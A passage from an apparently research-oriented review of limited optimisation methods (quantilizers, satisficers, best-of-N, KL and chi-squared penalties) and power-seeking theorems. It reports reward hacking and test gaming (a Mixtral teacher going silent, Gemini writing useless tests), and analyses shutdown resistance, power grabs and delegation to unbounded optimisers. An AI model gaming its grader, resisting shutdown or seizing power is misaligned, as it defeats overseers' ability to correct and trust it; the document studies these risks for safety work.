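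Heitzig then switched to agents that plan with a known model, which the project's researchers found worked much better. In a demonstration by Dima and colleagues, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid for ten steps with two measures to satisfy, and its final target was still inside the region it started with. The algorithm worked as designed, but such a small grid can't show whether the safety rules would restrain a capable agent.

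Heitzig's later work moves away from targets. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an agent that tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. To measure a person's power in bits, the agent squares the probability that the person can achieve each possible goal, adds up the squares and takes the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, because log₂(1² + 1²) = 1. If the only choice is between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, the person has 0 bits, because log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0.

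The agent prefers actions that increase a combined measure of everyone's power, but it keeps some randomness to avoid over-optimising. Heitzig and Potham think this might be safer than maximising an ordinary utility function. But the approach clearly departs from SatisfIA's original hypothesis that a powerful AI must never aim to maximise any function of the state of the world.

In *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) used targets in a different kind of system, a small model they built to approve or reject actions proposed by software agents. They based it on the economist Reinhard Selten's theory of aspiration adaptation, in which a decision-maker raises or lowers its desired level for each goal according to what is available. The model also has minimum levels that it may never give up, and it rejects every proposal if each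 one falls below a minimum. These minimums apply to each action separately, so a good average can't make up for a bad action, whereas in SatisfIA's algorithm it can.

In one set of tests, every proposed action was destructive, and the model refused all 80 times. But a simpler model with an added option to refuse did equally well, so Selten's theory wasn't needed to produce the refusals. The theory helped more when operators changed the minimum levels while the system was running. In one set of 48 paired cases, the model adjusted correctly in half, compared with a quarter for a model that received the same levels as text in its prompt.

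## What happens when limited optimisation is tried on real systems?

The main tests of quantilizers used small games and a simulated robot, with mixed results. Language models offer better evidence because developers routinely limit how far the models depart from a base distribution. One method, best-of-N sampling, has the same worst-case guarantee as a quantilizer. The penalty that developers usually add during reinforcement learning lacks this guarantee, although it looks like a similar safeguard.

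### Early tests in simple games

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in a few states. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the maximum reading. An ordinary reinforcement learner would stay in the shower. The alternative is a quantilizer that uses a reward threshold δ instead of a fixed fraction. It explores every state, lists those where the observed reward reaches δ, picks one at random and stays there.

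Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that at most a share f of the states give a false reading. Suppose also that good states are plentiful, so that at least a share 1 − δ of all states have a reward of δ or more. The agent then has at most an f/(1 − δ) chance of picking a false state, and its average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − f / (1 − δ))

The best threshold is 1 − √f, which guarantees at least (1 − √f)². If one state in 1,000 is false, the guarantee is about 0.94, so the agent loses at most about 0.06 compared with a perfect result. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary learner can lose nearly everything, because a false state may look best.

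Everitt and colleagues tried this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and up to four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. With four goals, the averages after a million steps were:

| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner (Q-learning) | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Learner with more random actions (softmax) | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Random choice among tiles above 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

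The last agent's results varied a great deal because it made one choice and kept to it, so most runs went well and the rest earned almost nothing. With a single goal tile, the same threshold gave an average of 0.049, far below the 0.45 expected from choosing between the goal and the corrupt tile with equal probability.

The softmax learner shows that adding randomness isn't enough. If 100 actions lead to a false state and one leads to a good state, an agent that picks an action at random will nearly always end up in the false state, while an agent that picks between the two states at random has an even chance of reaching the good one.

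This approach works best when exploits are rare and earn not much more reward than doing the task as intended. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues expected that an agent designed to accept the lower score could choose among many winning strategies.

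Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in 2019, using people's attempts as the base distribution. Each task had a proxy that a maximiser could exploit.

| Task | Proxy | True goal | What the maximiser did | Human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned over and fell | 3,835 |
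| Play video pinball | Game score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between bumpers | 380 |

Carey ranked the human attempts by the proxy, kept the top half, quarter, tenth or hundredth, and trained a neural network to copy those attempts. These quantilizers did better on the true goal than the maximiser in all three tasks. They clearly beat a network trained to copy all the attempts only in the hopping robot task, when trained on the top hundredth (q = 0.01). In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than that network.

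These results don't follow the pattern the theory suggests. The quantilizer had a guarantee only in Pinball, because that was the one task where the proxy never underrated an action. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. The top hundredth of 3,835 attempts is 38 examples, but the top hundredth of 380 is about four, which is very few for training a network. Carey also points out that the network only approximates the distribution it copies, while the guarantee applies to the exact one. The tests show that quantilizers can avoid these exploits, but imitation avoided them too, usually with results at least as good.

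### Best-of-N sampling

With a language model, designers can sample from the base distribution directly, as often as they like. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* that this method is practical because developers don't have to retrain the language model and only need to update the reward model when people's preferences change.

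Its guarantee has a short proof. Suppose the base model writes a particular answer y with probability p. Best-of-N can return y only if at least one of the N draws is y, and the chance of that is at most N × p. Therefore

P(best-of-N returns y) ≤ N × p

Best-of-N sampling makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is under the base model, so the expected hidden harm is at most N times the base model's. This is the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. If the base model writes malicious code in one answer out of a million, best-of-100 will return malicious code in at most one answer out of 10,000 on average, even if the reward model gives such code its highest score.

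The proof holds however the system chooses among the N answers, so developers can change the selection rule without losing the bound. Ichihara and colleagues compare several rules that subtract a penalty from the reward, for example when an answer differs from the model's usual ones. A simple rule based on sentence length did about as well as the more complicated ones, and sometimes better.

The bound requires independent draws from the base model, and it covers only one selection. If a program picks the best answer, has the model revise it ten ways, picks the best revision and repeats, the ratios can multiply from round to round, as they do when an agent quantilizes each step of a plan. A model trained to copy best-of-N's answers would keep the bound only if the copy were exact.

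Best-of-N also scores slightly lower on average than an exact quantilizer with the same limit. A 0.1-quantilizer always draws from the top tenth of the distribution, but the best of ten answers falls outside the top tenth about 35% of the time. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer. Developers accept this small loss because best-of-N needs no cut-off and takes only a few lines of code.

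*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the guarantee can be weak by constructing a case in which best-of-N falls short of a better policy by an amount that grows with √N times the reward model's error. The density ratio prevents the loss from growing any faster. Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times likelier, so the average squared error can grow at most N-fold and the typical error at most √N-fold. A reward model with a typical error of 0.05 on ordinary answers could therefore have a typical error of up to 0.5 on the answers that best-of-100 selects.

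### What a KL penalty allows

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. To limit drift, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the language model's KL divergence from the base model.

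As an earlier section showed, KL divergence can stay low while one rare output becomes far more likely. If the base model would write an answer one time in a billion, moving 1% of the model's probability to that answer makes it ten million times more likely but raises the KL divergence to only about 0.15 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Drawing two answers and keeping the better one has a higher KL divergence, 0.19 nats, although it can at most double the probability of any answer.

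The contrast is larger when more KL divergence is allowed. For best-of-N, the standard formula for KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 10 nats when N is 60,000. Best-of-60,000 would return the one-in-a-billion answer at most once in about 17,000 tries. Another policy with the same KL divergence could return it about half the time.

Limiting KL divergence is still a better safeguard than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event), the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that anything with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability.

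Training with a KL penalty also need not produce the worst case. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy weights each answer's base probability by exp(reward/β), as described earlier. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose β is 1 and ordinary answers score about 0. A one-in-a-billion answer that scores 10 will still appear only about once in 45,000 tries. If it scores 20, it will appear about a third of the time, and if it scores 30, almost every time. A fixed range of scores therefore limits the density ratio, so with scores between 0 and 10, no answer could become more than about 22,000 times likelier. But this limit depends on the scale of the scores, assumes that training reaches the ideal result, and disappears if scores have no maximum.

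The KL penalty also has a worst-case guarantee of its own. Ichihara and colleagues apply an earlier theorem to show that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to preparing for the worst possible error in the reward model, as long as the errors Δ satisfy

Σ γ(y) × exp(Δ(y) / β) ≤ 1

Here γ(y) is the base probability of answer y. With β equal to 1, the error on a one-in-a-billion answer can be at most about 21. Taylor's assumption limits only the average hidden cost, so it would allow a cost of a billion on that answer, which adds only 1 to the average. A KL penalty can protect against errors that grow slowly as answers become rarer, but only a limit on the density ratio also protects against enormous errors on very rare answers.

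### More optimisation, worse answers

To measure whether optimisation is improving a model, researchers need to know the true quality of its answers. Human judgements are expensive, so for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a team at OpenAI replaced them with judgements from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The team had the gold model judge 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models on the results. They then optimised early GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and used the gold model to check the GPT-3 models' answers.

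At first the gold score rose, but with more optimisation it fell, even as the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the formula

R = a × d − b × d²

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, or the best of about 150 answers. The whole improvement would be gone at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. The team settled on the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

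With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and fell in a similar way, but the same change in quality required much more KL divergence. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, and acted like stopping training early. The team warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

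Some methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, and the formula from the earlier reinforcement learning experiments fitted the results well. Correcting for a preference for long answers didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

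More human data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the data term, a bigger budget can't raise the limit and may lead to over-optimisation. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about a quarter.

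Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-N with N up to 8,192. The best gold score grew with √log M, as predicted, and this formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The gold model again stood in for human judges, so the experiment can't reveal errors that people make when they judge answers.

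Noisy labels can make the performance of best-of-N start to decline at a lower N. Ichihara and colleagues cite an experiment with 25% label noise, roughly the level of disagreement among real annotators, in which performance began to fall once N exceeded 16.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which over-optimising an imperfect proxy must reduce true quality. It also introduces HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best amount of selection, and Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates each time. In its experiments, limiting selection in these ways did significantly better than standard best-of-N, with little extra computation. But the proxy score keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so finding the peak requires an independent measure of quality. Designers face the same difficulty when they choose q for a quantilizer.

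### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can become useless if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A score above 1,000 then has a one-in-a-billion chance. Moving 1% of the probability to such answers raises the average score by about 10 and gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, as in the earlier example. A score above a million has a chance of one in 10¹⁸. Moving only one part in 100,000 of the probability there also raises the average by about 10, but gives a KL divergence of just 0.0003 nats. By moving probability further into the tail, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence.

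If those high scores are errors, the policy's true quality can stay at the base model's level however high the measured reward goes. The "catastrophe" in the title refers to this lack of improvement. The optimisation would cause harm only if the answers with large errors also tended to be harmful.

With light tails, this trick requires far too much KL divergence. If scores followed a normal distribution, producing answers 1,000 standard deviations above the mean 1% of the time would require about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no maximum, then relaxing the KL penalty increases true quality without limit.

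Selecting at random among high-scoring answers doesn't avoid the problem with heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues show that as the score threshold rises, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to that of the base model, provided the scoring errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail. A quantilizer with a very small q would therefore give answers no better on average than the base model's. Its limit on hidden harm would still hold but would be loose.

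They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. An automated search then found unusual text that the reward model scored highly, but using that text 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible text, so heavy tails might still exist.

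In theory, true quality should keep rising if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, but in the OpenAI experiments it fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, because answers that a reward model overrates tend to be bad. They conclude that something other than the KL penalty must also help explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works as well as it does.

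Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it can introduce another error. A stock-trading agent whose reward is capped for losses as well as profits would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both exceed the cap.

### A base model that can't rule things out

The penalty also depends on what the base model considers possible. Cohen and colleagues' proof about Bayesian base models, mentioned earlier, relies on a change in the agent's behaviour that incurs only a small penalty. The penalty is small because a careful predictor can't rule out that a person will act normally until something unprecedented happens and then follow some simple new rule.

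If the event and the rule take 20 extra bits to describe, the predictor assigns this possibility a probability of about one in a million. An agent that adopts the rule incurs a single penalty of about 14 nats and can then follow the rule indefinitely. The penalty is the same even if the real person would never behave that way.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. The model played a student in a conversation, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent earned a reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. The agent was trained under a strict KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

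With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher tried the same strategy with moderate success.

GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Ten nats corresponds to behaviour the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student in this way.

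Spreading the same KL budget over a longer conversation didn't make the silences less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more frequent. A low KL divergence per word can therefore be misleading, because one change with a high KL divergence may be enough to alter everything that follows.

A quantilizer using the same base model could also learn to be silent if q were as small as one in 22,000. This is partly because the base model gives too much probability to simple behaviour that people don't show. Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic base policy to put their "mightn't" principle into effect. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any predictor that remains plausible, and the remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. They couldn't test this policy because they had no practical way to compute it for a large language model.

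### A stricter penalty

Developers could also replace KL divergence with a measure that grows faster when an output becomes much more likely. One candidate is the chi-squared (χ²) divergence,

χ² = Σ γ(a) × (S(a) / γ(a) − 1)²

where γ is the base distribution and S is the agent's policy. Because the formula squares the density ratio, it penalises large increases heavily. Moving 1% of the probability to a one-in-a-billion answer costs 0.15 nats of KL divergence but gives a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

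Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r under the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy until the true reward is lower than the base policy's. They prove that a χ² penalty can guarantee an improvement. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

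(proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the matching penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

Suppose r is 0.8 and proxy scores follow a normal distribution. Choosing at random from the top half of actions by proxy score raises the proxy by 0.80 and has a χ² divergence of 1, so the true gain is at least (0.80 − 0.60)/0.8 = 0.25. Choosing from the top tenth raises the proxy by 1.75, but its χ² divergence is 9, so the formula subtracts 1.80 and no improvement is guaranteed.

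Designers still need to know the correlation between the proxy and true reward, and rare disasters can make their estimates too high. If one action in a billion reduced true reward by a billion without affecting the proxy, it would account for nearly all the variation in true reward, and the real correlation would be close to zero. An ordinary sample wouldn't contain that action, so the proxy would look much better than it was.

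Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and on a language model. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was the cars' average speed and the true goal was shorter commutes. The penalty was based on the difference between how much time the agent and the base policy spent in each state, as in Kosoy's version of the quantilizer. In all the environments, this worked better than comparing actions alone, and χ² was generally less sensitive than KL divergence to the strength of the penalty. A neural network had to estimate the divergence during training, so the exact guarantee didn't carry over to the experiments.

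The next table shows how much each kind of limit allows the probability of a one-in-a-billion output to rise in the worst case. The last two rows use a χ² divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.3 nats because those are the values for a 0.1-quantilizer.

| Limit on the policy | Highest possible chance of the output |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1 in 100 million |
| Best-of-10 sampling | 1 in 100 million |
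| χ² divergence of at most 9 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats | About 13% |

Only the quantilizer and best-of-N have Taylor's guarantee. A χ² limit gives a weaker guarantee that depends on both the average hidden cost and how much it varies. A KL limit gives no useful protection against rare outputs with enormous hidden costs, although it may work well when the reward model's errors are modest.

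### If the base model already seeks reward

Each of these limits compares a policy with a base model, which may itself have been trained with reinforcement learning. That training could have taught the base model to work out what its grader rewards and produce it, even when its users want something else.

This would matter for best-of-N because its guarantee is only relative to the model that writes the answers. If 20% of the model's answers favour its grader over the user, best-of-10 could return such an answer about 89% of the time without violating the guarantee. Developers could sample from an earlier version of the model instead, but it would probably be less capable.

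More varied training wouldn't necessarily prevent this. A trick that exploits one game's scoring helps only in that game, but working out what the grader rewards and doing it could help in almost any task. Developers who vary the training to discourage narrow tricks might therefore encourage this broader habit.

A KL penalty might do little to stop such a habit from forming. In the Mixtral experiment, the teacher incurred a large penalty when it first went silent but little more for staying silent. Continuing to follow a simple rule such as "do what the grader wants" could also add little to the penalty.

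## Do limited optimisers still seek power?

Most of the limits described so far guard against errors in the goal, but the chess robot in the first section had reason to resist being switched off even though its goal contained no error. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved in 2022 that this tendency extends beyond maximisers to many other decision rules, including some satisficers and quantilizers. Their proof for quantilizers, though, assumes a kind of base distribution that careful designers would avoid.

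### Most goals favour staying alive

The simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the character goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent gives these three endings the scores 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death gets the 10 in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, a maximiser goes right, because it has to survive to get the cherry or the apple.

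An agent that always picks the lowest score also survives in four cases out of six. The tendency to survive comes from the number of endings on each side, so it doesn't depend on the agent preferring high scores.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if swapping the scores of different outcomes can redirect its choice. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. Suppose that every assignment of scores that makes the rule favour A can be relabelled in n ways that make it favour B, and that no two of these relabellings produce the same assignment, even when they start from different assignments. Then at least n times as many assignments favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2.

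They show that this holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, if B contains n copies of A. Such rules include taking the best of several options drawn uniformly at random, and choosing at random with higher-utility options more likely.

The result also covers a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options. If its threshold is 3, it accepts any ending that scores 5 or 10. In the two cases where death scores 0, it always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable, so it survives half the time. Averaged over all six cases, it survives two-thirds of the time, the same as the maximiser.

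But a satisficer doesn't have to choose that way. An earlier section described an agent that considers its options in a fixed order, starting with the least disruptive. If the Pac-Man agent considered death first, it would choose death whenever that option scored 5 or 10, which is four cases out of six. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, because the agent's choice depends on the order of the options as well as their scores. So whether a satisficer tends to keep its options open depends largely on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which isn't determined by its threshold.

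### What the result assumes about quantilizers

For quantilizers, Turner and Tadepalli assume the base distribution is uniform, so every available outcome is equally likely. Suppose a robot can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves three open. Each of the four outcomes then has a probability of 25%.

A 0.5-quantilizer keeps the two best-scoring outcomes and picks one at random. Being off is among the best two in half of the possible rankings, and in those rankings the robot chooses it half the time. Averaged over all rankings, the robot therefore switches off one time in four.

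However, an agent that ignored the scores and drew from the same base distribution would also stay on three times in four, because the base is uniform and most outcomes involve staying on. A designer who wanted the robot to accept shutdown would not consider that base safe.

Now suppose that the base distribution comes from people who nearly always choose to switch off in this position. Being off has a probability of 97%, and each of the other outcomes has 1%. A 0.5-quantilizer can at most double the probability of an outcome, so it stays on at most 6% of the time. It reaches 6% only when all three of the other outcomes score higher than being off. A smaller q weakens this protection:

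| q | Average chance of staying on, over all rankings | Highest chance, in the worst ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 75% | 100% |

If the best-scoring outcome has a base probability of 1%, it makes up the entire top 1%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks it, as a maximiser would.

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to some uneven base distributions, as long as every outcome in the larger set is at least as likely as any outcome in the smaller one. The 97% example breaks this condition, so their theorem is compatible with Taylor's guarantee, which relies on a distribution in which dangerous actions are rare. The theorem shows the risk of spreading probability evenly over outcomes instead.

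A uniform distribution over outcomes is also very different from a uniform distribution over actions. Turner and Tadepalli compare driving to a randomly chosen destination with turning the steering wheel at random. A robot needs great skill to bring about a randomly chosen distant future, whereas a robot that sends random commands to its motors will probably fall over.

Whether an agent scores its moves or where it ends up can even reverse the prediction about whether it will stay alive. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose the player will die unless it first climbs down a ladder. An agent that scores the moves themselves will, under most assignments of scores, prefer one of the other four and die. An agent that scores where it ends up after 1,000 steps will usually climb down, because far more endings are possible if it survives.

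Better training methods may strengthen the tendency to seek power. An early deep-learning algorithm called DQN could not learn to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change in its rewards could redirect it to the rooms beyond. A later method, Go-Explore, explores much better, so it is probably much easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are generally easier to redirect, since a useful method can produce agents for many different tasks. A quantilizer with a human base distribution is harder to redirect, because it can only do what a person might have done, whatever its goal.

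### Rare power grabs

The best argument that a quantilizer would avoid seizing power comes from the limit on density ratios. If people in the agent's position would attempt a power grab with probability p, a quantilizer attempts one with a probability of at most

p / q

This holds no matter how useful power would be for the agent's goal, and it is why MIRI hopes quantilizers would be less likely to seize resources.

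The limit does not stop a quantilizer from gaining power in the ways people ordinarily do. Suppose that 30% of people given a project would start by raising money, one in 10,000 would commit fraud to get it, and one in a billion would try to take over a government. A 0.1-quantilizer might raise money every time, but it would commit fraud at most one time in 1,000 and attempt a takeover at most one time in 100 million.

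Even a very rare action becomes a concern if the agent makes enough decisions. Suppose that p is one in a million and q is 0.01. The quantilizer can then attempt a power grab in up to one decision out of 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one attempt could be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

People making the same decisions would have about a 1% chance. This calculation treats each attempt as a single act. A takeover made up of many harmless-looking steps could be even more likely, because the density ratios of the steps multiply.

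Quantilizing once over the whole series of decisions doesn't solve the problem. People would make an attempt in about 1% of such series, and dividing 1% by a q of 0.01 gives an upper limit of 100%, which rules out nothing. To keep that limit at about 1%, the designers would have to set q = 1, and the system would merely imitate people. If p were one in a billion, they could lower q to 0.001 and keep the same limit.

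These worst cases occur only if the power grab scores well enough to be in the top fraction every time. That would be a very pessimistic assumption for a harm unrelated to the goal, but it is more realistic for power-seeking. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right that power helps with most goals, power grabs that could succeed will often rank near the top.

The small value of p may also be misleading. People seldom try to take over the world, partly because they don't want to and partly because they would fail. Suppose one person in 100 would be willing, and one in 10,000 of those ever sees a realistic opportunity, which gives the one in a million used above. A very capable AI might have such an opportunity in most of its decisions. If the designers define the base distribution as what a person would do with the AI's abilities, p could be close to one in 100, and a 0.01-quantilizer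 could attempt a takeover every time. If they use records of what people have done, p stays small, but the records contain little guidance on how to use abilities that no person has had.

### Would a quantilizer build a maximiser?

A quantilizer could stay within its limits and still cause trouble by delegating its task to a system that has no limits. Taylor and Yudkowsky give different reasons to think it wouldn't do this.

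Taylor's reason is the p/q limit applied to building maximisers. A quantilizer can build one at most 1/q times as often as people would.

Yudkowsky's reason, in Arbital, is that a maximiser would steer the world towards one particular result that was very unlikely beforehand. The quantilizer described there compares outcomes with what would happen if the AI did nothing. If the result had a one-in-a-billion chance in that case, a 0.01-quantilizer of this kind could raise the chance to at most one in 10 million. It therefore can't build a machine that would reliably bring the result about, however easy the machine is to build.

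The two versions differ where people already build powerful optimisers. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that AI agents able to carry out complex plans could replace human workers, which gives companies a strong economic reason to create them. Suppose that 2% of engineers asked to plan a company's deliveries would train an optimising agent to do it, and that those agents get the best results. Taylor's limit would then allow a 0.02-quantilizer to train such an agent every time.

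Her bound on hidden costs would still hold, but the selection favours the agents that score best, which may also be the most powerful. If one in 20 of the engineers' agents is strong enough to be dangerous, people build a dangerous one 0.1% of the time, and a 0.001-quantilizer could build one every time. Past records may also understate the danger, because the same engineering habits produce stronger agents as the technology improves.

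Yudkowsky's version handles this case better because it limits what the delivery agent can bring about, even if training such agents is common. But it also limits good results. If a disease has a one-in-10,000 chance of disappearing within ten years without the AI's help, a 0.01-quantilizer can raise that chance to at most 1%. Arbital warns that such an agent might steer away from good long-term outcomes because they were improbable to begin with.

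Designers using Taylor's version could remove delegation from the base distribution so that the quantilizer never delegates. But it is difficult to decide what counts as delegation. Arbital points out that even a thermostat forces part of its surroundings towards a particular state. Banning every device that does this would exclude thermostats, while banning only the building of complete AI systems would miss many systems between the two.

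Designers also can't assume that a plan is mild because it takes little effort. Yudkowsky observes that a clever enough person may eventually find it easier to build an AI to do the work than to do it themselves. He would prefer an agent's limit on optimisation to include the optimising done by anything it builds. The agent could then build another agent as mild as itself, but not a stronger one. This would solve the delegation problem if someone could measure optimisation across a chain of machines, but nobody has shown how to do that.

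### Do the theorems predict real behaviour?

The argument so far has taken for granted that capable agents would usually want power. Several philosophers doubt that the theorems establish this.

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and, the strongest, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The Pac-Man argument at best supports the second claim, since an agent can avoid death without trying to control everyone else.

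Counting outcomes also has a problem. Thorstad imagines replacing an AI's off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which it might do something like count sheep. The AI can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland has 297 states and staying in the real world still leads to three outcomes, a maximiser would enter Dreamland under 99% of the possible rankings.

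If the theorists accept this conclusion, designers seem to have an easy way to make AIs give up power. The theorists could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then they can no longer infer much from shutdown being a single state. This reply is more plausible, and it means that a figure such as "three times in four" depends on how someone has divided up the outcomes, so it isn't an estimate of how often a real robot would resist shutdown.

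Another objection is that training doesn't shuffle an agent's values at random. Thorstad considers someone who could help an old woman across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping her is the best option in only a quarter of the possible arrangements of these values. That doesn't mean a decent person was lucky to avoid becoming a criminal, because upbringing doesn't shuffle values. The same could be true of an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training.

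Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training a capable agent on different reward functions would give it different internal goals, so that most reward functions would produce agents that seek power. Even if they are right, this may not hold for the reward functions designers use, which aren't chosen at random.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that such theorems often describe agents that are clever enough to defeat humanity but have the simple psychology of a reinforcement learner. The theorems also leave out moral understanding, which language models already show to some degree. In the later paper, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an already dated OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

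This is weak evidence about what a model would do under strong optimisation. In the MONA experiments described earlier, ordinary training taught Gemini 1.5 Flash to write the same useless test ten times. A model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it if training rewards it. But the cheating was far less serious than a takeover, so the experiments don't establish the strongest of Thorstad's three claims either.

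Thorstad also reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumed almost nothing about how designers choose an AI's goals and found only a few convergent aims: keeping options open, keeping present goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow doesn't think this amounts to seeking power over people. Disempowering humanity might even close off options by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

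### When is power worth having?

Tarsney defends a more limited version of the thesis, assuming an expected utility maximiser whose goals are unknown, so that no outcome is more likely than any other to be the one it values most. An agent has more power when it can give the possible outcomes a wider range of probabilities.

If one position allows everything that another allows and more, such an agent is more likely than not to prefer it. If the position allows a wider range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to prefer it and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. Survival is roughly such a case, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing, which gives much the same result as being dead, but it can also do other things.

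Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that these results are mathematically simple but thinks they are informative, because they apply to survival and gathering information. Their main weakness is that real choices usually open some options and close others, and then there may be no way to say which position is more powerful without knowing the agent's goals.

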